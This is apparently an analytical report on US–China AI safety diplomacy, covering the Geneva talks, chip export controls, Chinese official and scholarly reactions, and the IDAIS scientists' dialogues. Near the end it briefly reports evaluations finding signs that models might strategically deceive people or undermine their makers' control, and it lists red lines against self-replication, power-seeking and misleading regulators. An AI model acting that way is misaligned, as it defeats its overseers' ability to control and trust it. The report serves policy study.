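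Beijing's choice of lead department is the firmest evidence for a mismatch. China's Foreign Ministry gave the job to the department that manages relations with the United States, rather than to its arms control department, which handles international negotiations on AI governance. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of US–China relations, much as it treats climate talks with Washington, and that AI safety came second. Project Syndicate's essay reaches the same view and gives a reason unrelated to chips. It argues that China's leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts or company chiefs.

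The rest of Singer's description is open to dispute. Asia Society maintains that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva and that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the talks. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy rather than testing models, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what "technical" means. The Chinese delegation included diplomats as well as people from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which issues China's binding rules on AI. Project Syndicate's essay credits the meeting with including agencies that govern the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander, who also blame a mismatch, describe the talks as focused on military uses of AI, but neither readout mentions military AI or lists a defence ministry among the participants. The safest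 conclusion is that American technology officials met a delegation led by Chinese officials who handle relations with the United States.

The mismatch may itself have resulted from the controls. If Beijing sent diplomats because the controls were its chief grievance, then the controls damaged the meeting by affecting who attended. But China's habits on climate and its insistence on political control suggest that it would have sent the same people anyway, which would make the mismatch a separate cause. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. According to the same essay, China resisted American efforts to separate AI risk from the controls, and many Chinese specialists thought the risks were abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting their industry.

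If Washington had imposed no controls, the Chinese delegation would have lost its main complaint, but it might not have become much more interested in the dangers the Americans wanted to discuss. In the months before Geneva, the Geopolitechs commentator sat in on several expert discussions of AI governance, where the Americans worried whether China took catastrophic risks seriously and most of the Chinese experts worried about their country's right to develop AI. Singer believes that concern about extreme risks was largely one-sided in 2024 and that Chinese interest has grown since.

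Chhabra's role made it harder to keep AI safety separate from chip controls. He had brought Washington's departments into line behind the controls, and in Geneva he was asking Chinese officials to discuss the dangers of AI without discussing the controls. Neither readout records an objection to his presence. Still, he is the clearest example for critics who say that one network of people produced both the controls and the safety agenda, though he showed little sign of being an AI safety advocate.

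### The second round that both governments promised

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Wang Yi and Xi in Beijing at the end of August 2024. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". Sullivan told reporters much the same, though he spoke only of working towards another round (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

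They reached this agreement while arguing about technology. Wang urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and science. Sullivan replied that Washington would keep restricting technologies that could be used against it, and he described a "vigorous give-and-take" that left the two sides disagreeing on some points. When Beijing agreed in August to another round, it knew the controls would stay.

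The same Chinese summary lists a video call between the two militaries' regional commanders alongside the AI talks. By November, the White House could count contact between those commanders among the year's achievements, but the second round of AI talks had no date.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the American election. Both affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before. According to Asia Society, it remains the only concrete understanding on AI they have reached.

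Both governments linked the AI passage of their summit readouts to the earlier talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) describes the presidents as "building on" their AI dialogue and on their support for each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) uses the phrase "on this basis". In both texts, the phrase introduces a general commitment to deal with AI risks and make AI safer, and the nuclear commitment follows in a separate sentence. The ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published earlier the same day, includes the nuclear sentence but not the general commitment, so Beijing evidently did not treat the two as inseparable.

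Washington had also sought this commitment since before Geneva. The State Department had urged China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would make decisions about nuclear weapons, and officials briefing reporters in May would not say whether the subject would come up. A week after the talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, recommended human control of nuclear weapons as the next topic, which suggests that outsiders did not think Geneva had settled it. Beijing agreed "after months of reported resistance", according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

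In Lima a reporter pointed out to Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a similar statement in Seoul, and asked how its position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. When another question assumed that the two sides had negotiated the text beforehand, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). That places the change in the year that included the Geneva talks, but Sullivan did not link it to them. He also held regular talks with Wang Yi, who sat in on the Lima meeting, and the two could have settled the matter in those talks. Unofficial contacts may also have helped. According to Brookings' *From Geneva, AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026), the long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua has taken up new issues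 before the governments had fully worked out their positions.

The commitment probably changed little in practice. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each government had its own reasons for keeping people in charge of its nuclear weapons, and that they negotiated only when and where to say so. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would let a machine decide to use those weapons. He described a longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on basically anything in either field. Given that danger, the statement was worth having as a beginning.

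The Lima statement was therefore a modest success for US–China diplomacy on AI, and the Geneva talks may have contributed to it. It was less clearly a success for the Geneva channel. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, a news item about the talks, reports Helen Toner's view that the real test would be whether they continued, and for two years they did not. Even so, the statement is evidence against any claim that the controls made agreement on AI risk impossible. In Lima, Xi attacked Washington's "small yard, high fences" policy of strict controls on a small set of technologies and Biden defended it, but both endorsed the nuclear commitment.

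### Why the talks lapsed

The Biden administration, which began the talks, remained in office for eight months after Geneva. For almost sixteen months after that, from January 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration had no official AI channel with China. An explanation for the freeze may fit one of these periods but not the other.

#### The chip controls

If the controls caused the freeze, Beijing might have made a second round conditional on easing them, or cancelled it in protest at a new restriction. China has broken off other talks with the United States and has usually said so publicly. The August and November readouts contain no such condition for the AI talks and no threat to end them. In both months, Beijing attacked the controls and endorsed the AI dialogue in the same document.

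The United States next tightened export controls on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting and seven weeks before Biden left office. That could have ended the already slim chance of a second round before the inauguration.

The chip controls could more plausibly have discouraged China from pursuing a second round than led it to refuse one. The phrase "at an appropriate time" let either government put off another meeting without refusing it. Chinese officials who saw no prospect of movement on chips would have had little reason to press for a date, and outsiders could not have told their reluctance from ordinary delay. It is therefore more plausible that the controls made the Geneva meeting less substantive than that they prevented a second one.

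#### Hostile rhetoric

Some Chinese commentators objected to American language. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences took the American briefing before Geneva, together with the administration's plans for new restrictions, as a sign that hardliners in Washington would not change. Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused Washington of weaponising AI. Both were speaking to a state newspaper whose editors wanted that message. They were responding to government officials, and neither mentioned AI safety advocates.

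If rhetoric had done the damage, we would expect official Chinese complaints to be about words. Xi's complaint in Lima comes closest. He said that countries should not overstretch the idea of national security or use it as a pretext to contain others. That is almost an explicit objection to security framing, but he raised it as an objection to restrictions on trade and technology. Because he was complaining about both the policy and Washington's reason for it, we can't tell how much he would have minded the reason alone.

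#### The make-up of the delegations

A mismatch between the delegations can explain why the meeting was disappointing, but it explains less well why there was no second one, since either government could have sent different people. Both sides also described the Geneva talks as constructive and agreed in August to hold another round. The mismatch may have mattered indirectly, because a meeting that produces little gives officials on either side no strong reason to push for another when they have more pressing business.

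#### Missing institutions

Asia Society argues that the officials with authority over AI models were not the ones who could evaluate them. In the United States, the largest group of model-testing experts is in the Commerce Department, at what is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has no power to decide whether a company releases a model. In China, no agency has a clear mandate to assess the most advanced systems. The Geneva channel therefore depended on a handful of officials and the presidents' goodwill. Asia Society reports that neither the channel nor Seth Center's post at the State Department survived the change of administration.

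The military talks, counternarcotics work and AI dialogue agreed at Woodside all had the backing of the same two presidents and faced the same chip controls and the same election. The military talks resumed through established meetings, including annual defence policy talks and a maritime safety forum, but the AI dialogue had no such meetings to return to and met only once. This supports the institutional explanation, but the chip controls could also explain the difference, because they affect AI most directly and Chinese officials had less reason to raise semiconductors in talks about fentanyl.

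Weak institutions also cannot explain why talks restarted when they did. Both governments still lacked the institutions Asia Society wants when Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May 2026. The lack of those institutions makes talks easier to disrupt, but another cause is needed to end them.

#### The election and the new administration

In August 2024 Sullivan said that Chinese officials recognised elections and transitions as sensitive periods. Both governments had reason to delay. A Chinese diplomat would be reluctant to put effort into working with a counterpart who might be gone in January, and an American one had only a few months left to act. Ordinary slowness could also have prevented a second round, even if nobody wanted it to fail. It took six months to get from Woodside to Geneva, and a second round arranged at the same speed after the August agreement would have taken place at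 the end of February 2025, after Biden had left office.

The change of government best explains the longer gap. A week after Geneva, RSIS had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan was asked in Lima whether Trump would honour the agreement on AI, and said he had no assurances about that or anything else. The new administration then dropped the language of AI safety. The handover alone does not account for sixteen months without talks, though, and Trump eventually agreed to new ones. After the first few months, the new administration's attitude is a more likely reason the channel stayed closed than the change of officials.

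It is harder to tell what Beijing wanted during that period. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the two governments to revive their official AI dialogue, according to AI Safety in China. He was not speaking for the government, but scholars at state institutions rarely call in public for something their leaders oppose. His appeal suggests that by then the main obstacle was in Washington.

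#### General distrust

Distrust affected how each side understood the other's motives. The Project Syndicate essay reports that many Chinese specialists thought the American approach to AI talks was disingenuous, or a ploy to keep China in second place. But distrust alone doesn't explain why the AI talks stopped while military talks went on, because it was there throughout. Xi said in Lima that the two governments had restarted or created more than twenty channels of communication over the previous four years, most of them on subjects where the two sides were at least as suspicious of each other.

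#### Which causes cannot be separated

The change of administration and what followed it account for most of the freeze, nearly sixteen of its twenty-four months. The causes are harder to separate in the eight months under Biden. Export controls added to the distrust, which gave Chinese experts a reason to see American talk of safety as a cover for the controls. Complaints about security rhetoric came with complaints about export rules. The choice of Chinese delegates may have contributed to Geneva's poor results, or it may have reflected what Beijing wanted from the meeting. In the autumn of 2024, Beijing would have behaved much the same whether it was quietly holding out over chips or waiting to see who won the US election.

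Records from August to November 2024 would be the most useful evidence for why there was no second round. If American officials proposed dates and their Chinese counterparts replied by asking about chips, the export controls did more harm than the published record suggests. If neither side proposed a date, the election and the lack of anyone responsible for the talks are probably a sufficient explanation.

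## What have Chinese officials and experts said about the controls and AI safety?

Because the private exchanges from the autumn of 2024 are unavailable, the best evidence of how the chip controls affected Beijing is what Chinese officials, state media and scholars have said in public. Official statements carry the most weight because they commit the government, though officials also word them to gain an advantage. State media show which arguments Beijing is willing to see published. Scholars do not speak for the government, but several advise it or regularly meet American experts, and they explain their reasoning at greater length.

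Chinese officials and experts may object to the controls, to the race narrative or to AI safety itself. Objections to the controls show only that the controls caused resentment. Supporting the charge against AI safety advocates requires evidence that Chinese people came to distrust AI safety because some of its American supporters backed the controls. This is harder to judge because Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both the "safety" in "AI safety" and the "security" in "national security", so translators have to choose.

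### Official statements

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, Beijing's outline of how the world should manage AI, in October 2023, a day after Washington announced tighter chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry protested against "unilateral bullying tactics", according to Global Times.

In October 2023, a year after the first US chip controls, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs criticized such restrictions and endorsed work on AI risk in the same document. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The Initiative came out a day after the US tightened its controls, too soon to have been drafted in response, so these objections were probably aimed at the 2022 controls. It also calls for tests graded by level of risk, and for AI that people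 can review, monitor, trace and always control. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis, *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, concludes that Beijing was protecting its access to AI but that the Initiative's substance may leave room for collaboration with the West. About two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk.

Chinese officials objected to the security framing again in February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The Foreign Ministry said China attached great importance to AI safety and opposed drawing ideological lines or stretching the idea of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*, a Slovak news report. The Trump administration had dropped the language of AI safety, so safety advocates had little to do with the framing Beijing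 objected to.

Xi gave the most authoritative statement, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. One of its four points concerned risk. He asked countries to set up monitoring, early-warning and emergency systems and to keep AI under human control. In the next sentence he urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". The Chinese verb, *fanhua* (泛化), means to apply something too broadly. Near the end he returned to loss of control. In the official English he asks for constant refinement of the measures against it, but in the Chinese he says that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve those measures.

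Foreign readers have tended to notice only one half of this or the other. AP's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) reports in its headline that Xi chided the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that fears human extinction from AI, quotes the passage on human control but stops just before the sentence about national security.

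Xi did not mention chips. He had made almost the same complaint about restrictions on trade and technology in Lima, and in Shanghai he made it in the middle of his remarks on AI risk. That is the closest a Chinese leader has come to objecting specifically to the security framing of AI. But his complaint was about governments that invoke national security, and he wanted more work on AI risk. Neither he nor the 2023 initiative made that work conditional on lifting the controls.

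The Foreign Ministry has also objected to the race narrative without mentioning restrictions. On 5 June 2026, its spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation" (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

### State media

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, came closer to objecting to AI safety itself. On 30 August 2026, with official talks expected within weeks, it set conditions for them. Washington first had to prove that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also asked for a clear distinction between genuine security threats and lesser matters, and accused Anthropic of bad behaviour.

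The demand for equal rules is not hostile to AI safety, since American advocates want audits of American companies too. The suspicion behind it is more troubling. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian warned safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, believes that Chinese officials saw Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls and now fear it will use AI safety the same way. Critics of the advocates describe the same mechanism, and it is plausible, but Thorbecke is inferring the views of officials who have not said this themselves.

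State media also attack American rhetoric that has nothing to do with AI safety. In Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), an editor at the Communist Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, complained about American defence officials, think-tank experts and an article in The Economist on AI-based warfare. He compared the new restrictions with CoCom, the Cold War committee Western governments used to deny technology to the communist bloc. His targets were China hawks, and his argument did not depend on anyone in Washington worrying about losing control of AI.

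### Reactions to Anthropic and its chief executive

Anthropic is a more direct test, because Amodei both advocates AI safety and supports the controls. In September 2025 the company barred Chinese-controlled firms from using its services, saying they might build applications for hostile military and intelligence agencies or train their own models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. *商业炒作!美国一AI模型扬言禁止中企使用*, a Chinese-language Global Times report by Li, dismisses the move in its headline as commercial hype. It cites an executive who told the Financial Times that the bar would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Claude was already unavailable to users in China, so the bar presumably mattered most to Chinese-owned firms elsewhere.

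The Foreign Ministry replied that China opposed turning technology and trade into political issues, tools or weapons. It uses similar language about export controls, and in the reply that Li quotes, it does not distinguish between a company worried about AI risk and a government worried about China. Anthropic had given the ministry little reason to do so, since the company's own explanation cited hostile armies and commercial competition.

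Chinese commentary was friendlier when Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon. In early 2026 the company refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the US government told agencies to phase out the company's products. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the state newspaper China Daily that language models were not reliable enough for either purpose, and that the American push for military AI could set off a global arms race. His remarks appear in Yang (2026), *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, on Fudan's website. He agreed with Anthropic's judgement of the technology, which suggests that the company's name alone did not discredit a safety argument in China.

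The hostility returned after Anthropic published a policy paper on two possible futures for AI in 2028, which urged Washington to do more to slow China down. The paper came out on 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), a staff article in a state newspaper, called the timing inexplicable and complained that the company had not advocated dialogue instead. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at a centre on AI governance there described the paper more calmly. They listed it with a congressional bill on chip-making equipment and a White House memorandum on distillation, as evidence that the safety company and China hawks in Washington were both pushing for tighter controls.

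Amodei then published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. In it he also called for continued restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chip-making machines, arguing that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Global Times replied the next day that the essay looked like a plea for global AI security but was really a "Cold War playbook". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

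This reaction supports the charge better than any other from China. A prominent advocate made a proposal that needed China's help, and a state newspaper told its readers to ignore it because of its chip restrictions. Guo was more careful. He was answering a question about Amodei's warnings on China, and he asked all parties to work together, so by "fearmongering" he may not have meant warnings about AI. Beijing might also have refused a slowdown without chip restrictions, since it would have frozen China in second place. On the day Guo spoke, Trump attacked calls for a slowdown for the opposite reason, saying that they could let China overtake the United States.

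Other events had also soured the mood. A few days before the essay appeared, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. The hostile reactions to Anthropic all date from September 2025 or later, so they can't explain why official talks lapsed in 2024. But they do show how an advocate's support for controls can now undermine a safety proposal.

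### Scholars who work on AI safety

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), accused the United States in February 2025 of "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation" by trying to block China's technological progress (Fu, 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*). She described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, the risks of today's applications and the risks of future systems, and added geopolitical interference as another. She also made the point about interference in the Chinese-language record of her Paris remarks, which CISS published as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*.

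Fu was objecting to American technology policy, but she wanted more cooperation on AI safety. She had just shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about catastrophic AI risks. Bengio feared that criminals would misuse open-source models, while Fu thought openness made flaws easier to find. But she praised the international safety report he had led and wrote that leading Chinese scientists broadly agreed with their foreign peers about AI safety. She clearly did not see Bengio as part of the American effort to hold China back.

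Her deputy at the centre, Xiao Qian, has explained how distrust might stop cooperation even when both sides see the same danger. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote that Western governments tend to think rules and openness can gradually build trust, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. Without it, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology can look riskier than none. She added that many in China see a strategy of containment behind American talk of security. If she is right about Chinese diplomats, the controls could have made them willing to discuss less, even if they never asked for anything in return. She also thinks AI is weakening this habit of putting trust first, because an accident could harm both countries whether or not they trust each other.

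Xiao's examples of harmful rhetoric come mainly from government. She criticizes official Trump administration documents for calling on America to win the AI race. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (13 May 2026), she warns that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if people treat every advance in AI as a gain for one country and a loss for the other. She mentions export controls as one of several policies that Washington justifies on security grounds.

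In her September essay, however, she treated two American documents on AI security from June 2026 as signs that the governments were converging, even though she noted that both place AI safety "firmly within a national security framework". A government that worries about cyberattacks and the misuse of AI has a reason to discuss them with other governments. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, objected to Washington presenting Chinese AI itself as the threat. She asked both sides to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to tone down talk of rivalry. She also faulted Beijing for not publishing its own agenda, which left Americans to propose most of the topics.

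Other Chinese experts published their views around Trump's visit in May 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarised them.

| Who | Date | What they wanted governments to discuss | What they objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | 11 and 12 May | Extending the nuclear commitment to other powers; agreed red lines; loss of control over AI agents; terrorist misuse | None reported |
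| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | 12 May | Methods of testing AI; exercises simulating an emergency; a channel for reporting incidents | The race narrative |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign-policy think tank | 13 May | Loss of control and its effects on nuclear, biological and financial security | None reported |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | 14 May | Incident reports; loss of control; cyberattacks; nuclear red lines | Rules that Washington alone defines; security as an excuse for restrictions |

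None of these summaries mentions chip controls. The experts may have complained about them elsewhere, since the newsletter's publisher, Concordia AI, is a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety and had reason to select their comments on safety. Even so, four sets of Chinese specialists wrote about AI risk at length without making the controls their main subject.

Cai objected most pointedly to how Americans use the word "security". She did not want governments to use AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian technology and scientific exchange as security matters. She also said China would not be "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had written alone. She accepted AI safety as a subject but rejected American control of it, and she wanted the two countries to exchange accident reports and methods of testing models.

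Dong Ting, also at Tsinghua, went further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, where she criticised the selective release of Mythos, a model that its maker, Anthropic, considered too dangerous for general use. She argued that Americans had judged the model's risks by American standards, and that access to it followed "geopolitical camps" more closely than safety records. Cai had warned about what might happen, while Dong was objecting to how a company and a government had already practised AI safety. Even so, she was asking for better proof of safety, as her title shows.

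### The remark that Samm Sacks heard

The participant whom Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in July 2025 said that the Trump administration's newly published AI Action Plan had weakened the people in China who argue for stricter safety rules, Transformer reported. An official who wants to slow Chinese companies down for safety's sake has a weaker case if Washington has just announced a race for global dominance. None of the scholars above says that American rhetoric had this effect.

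A single remark can show that at least one person in these debates felt the effect, but not how many others did or whether any Chinese rule became weaker as a result. The remark is also second-hand, from an unnamed speaker, and Sacks herself criticizes the rivalry framing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement", but she did not give an example either.

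According to Concordia AI figures that Thorbecke cites, Chinese researchers published about 60 per cent more papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems in April 2026 than in June 2025. This suggests that the plan did not badly discourage safety work. But research is easier than regulation, and only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the previous year. The participant may therefore have been right about binding rules, which cost companies money.

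Chinese leaders had another reason to go easy on companies. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), Beijing had begun to emphasise AI innovation by 2023, two years before the Action Plan, in the hope of reviving the economy after its COVID-19 lockdowns. American rhetoric could have strengthened that preference but did not create it. Since AI safety advocates had little influence on the plan, the remark is better evidence against the race narrative than against the advocates.

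### What China has done

Actions are better evidence than statements, and the first test came a week after the Geneva talks. At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the successor to the Bletchley summit, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on AI safety, but China did not. (The Seoul statement that a reporter mentioned to Sullivan in Lima was a different one, on military AI, from that September.) However, Zhipu, a Beijing developer, joined 15 other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

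The chip controls may not explain China's absence, since they were already in force when it signed at Bletchley six months earlier. Its leaders generally prefer to negotiate about AI at the United Nations, which would explain the absence equally well. Zhipu's signature shows that a Chinese company could make a safety promise in a Western-led forum even when its government stayed out, presumably without the government objecting.

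In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks, the Communist Party gave AI safety its strongest endorsement yet. The Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party leadership that sets economic and social policy, adopted the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. The decision didn't specify which risks the system would cover, but the Carnegie study quotes a follow-up People's Daily article in which a provincial official called for research on frontier safety technology. Also in July, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated". Chinese leaders were therefore taking up AI safety at home while the official channel with Washington was lapsing.

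In February 2025, at the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented it as China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and found that those worried about catastrophic risk had spent years working towards such a body, but that the government probably backed it mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions. The association represents China abroad and does not appear to test models. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of its English name.

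The association shows that Beijing wanted to talk with foreigners about catastrophic risk outside the United Nations, more than two years into the chip controls. It is weaker evidence of whether Chinese leaders would restrict their own companies. By mid-2025, Singer and colleagues had seen no sign that the association's work had led to domestic rules requiring serious tests of advanced models.

Some of its member institutions do run tests. In July 2025, the month the American Action Plan came out, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk. Its researchers found biological and chemical dangers in most of the models and signs that several might deceive people strategically. American developers have reported similar problems. The evaluation is the most concrete Chinese evidence of concern about the dangers that AI safety advocates fear.

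### Bargaining tactic or sincere grievance?

Beijing may complain about chip controls because it thinks them unjust or because it hopes for a concession, and several of its habits fit the second explanation. The Foreign Ministry uses a few stock phrases whether the subject is chips, a speech by Vance or a company's terms of service. Yuyuan Tantian issued its conditions shortly before a summit, when pressure is most useful. Portraying Washington as a monopolist also helps China win support from developing countries, to which Xi promised 5,000 training places in his Shanghai speech. The Fudan assistants described chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which implies that Washington could show its sincerity by selling some to China.

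But Beijing did not rush to accept chips when Washington offered them. Reuters reported during the May 2026 summit that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200. Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan assistants wrote later that month, and Trump said China had chosen not to approve the purchases. The assistants explained that the US government would take a share of the revenue and that testing the chips on American soil raised fears of tampering. They also thought China was unlikely to rely on chips that Washington could cut off for critical infrastructure. If the complaint were only a way to get more chips, Beijing would probably have accepted more quickly, though it may also have wanted to protect its own chipmakers.

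The scholars' arguments are harder to dismiss as tactics. Tsinghua published Xiao's May essay in Chinese the following month, in the collection *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and the Chinese version opens with the same warning against seeing AI only as a contest. In September she also criticised her own government's preparations, which people repeating a negotiating line rarely do. The belief that Washington meant to hold China back was also reasonable, since Sullivan had publicly called for as large a lead as possible.

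Beijing probably sincerely suspects that the controls are meant to contain China, and also uses that suspicion when convenient, which would explain why its officials keep attending talks while protesting about them. Yuyuan Tantian was still warning about containment seven months after Washington eased its rules on H200-class chips in January 2026. But by then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, so this doesn't show whether easing the rules alone would have reduced the suspicion. The suspicion need not stop officials from meeting, but it gives them reason to withhold details of how Chinese models fail, in case Washington uses those details to justify further restrictions.

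## Did the dialogues between scientists suffer?

The suspicion that gives Chinese officials reason to hold back in official talks could have harmed the scientists' meetings too, because most of the Chinese participants work for state universities and laboratories, and Anthropic, one of the Western companies represented, campaigns for chip controls. But scientists can meet without waiting for their governments to agree on a date or an agenda, and they sign statements in their own names.

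The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began a year after the first controls, so they have no earlier period for comparison. Their history shows only whether such meetings could take place under the controls.

### What the scientists signed

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, hosts the IDAIS series with local partners. The organisers' own record, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, describes four meetings and lists the signatories of each statement.

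| Meeting | Leading signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Fu Ying | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Hinton, Xue Lan | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
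| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Bengio, Fu Ying | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |

Hinton, Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, and Hinton is also a Nobel laureate. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang and Xue at Tsinghua. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the Ditchley meeting to 18–20 October 2023, the month Washington announced its first tightening of the chip controls. IDAIS gives the date as 31 October, the eve of the Bletchley summit, but that is probably when the group released its statement. China Focus counts a fifth meeting, in London, but gives no date and mentions no statement.

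The scientists' demands became more specific over time. At Ditchley they called in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. In Venice they called AI safety a "global public good", something that benefits everyone whoever pays for it, and described institutions to provide it. Developers would have to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. States could enforce common standards on one another by, for example, making market access depend on compliance, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Fu Ying, who later accused Washington of poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation, signed the Venice statement. She and the other Chinese signatories were evidently willing to consider trade penalties for unsafe AI, provided that the standards were global.

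The Shanghai meeting dealt with deception by AI systems. The signatories pointed to growing evidence that some existing systems were able and inclined to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verify that nobody crossed the red lines. On the second day of the meeting, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. The scientists signed their statement anyway, then presented it to senior Chinese officials and company executives.

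Chinese participation also grew. Going by the affiliations IDAIS lists, people from Chinese institutions made up 4 of the 19 signatories at Ditchley, 13 of 24 in Beijing, 11 of 31 in Venice and 15 of 32 in Shanghai. The meetings are less clearly a channel between China and the United States, since only three signatories in Beijing worked at American universities and many of the best-known Westerners were based in Canada or Britain.

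### The Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement contains the most widely quoted demands of the series. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* starts from the possibility that AI poses catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes, and offers a first list of limits that later meetings could extend. In plain words, the limits are these:

- An AI system should not copy itself or improve itself without people's approval.
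- It should not take steps to gain undue power or influence.
- It should not greatly help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- It should not be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or comparable harm.
- It should not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines, or how likely it is to do so.

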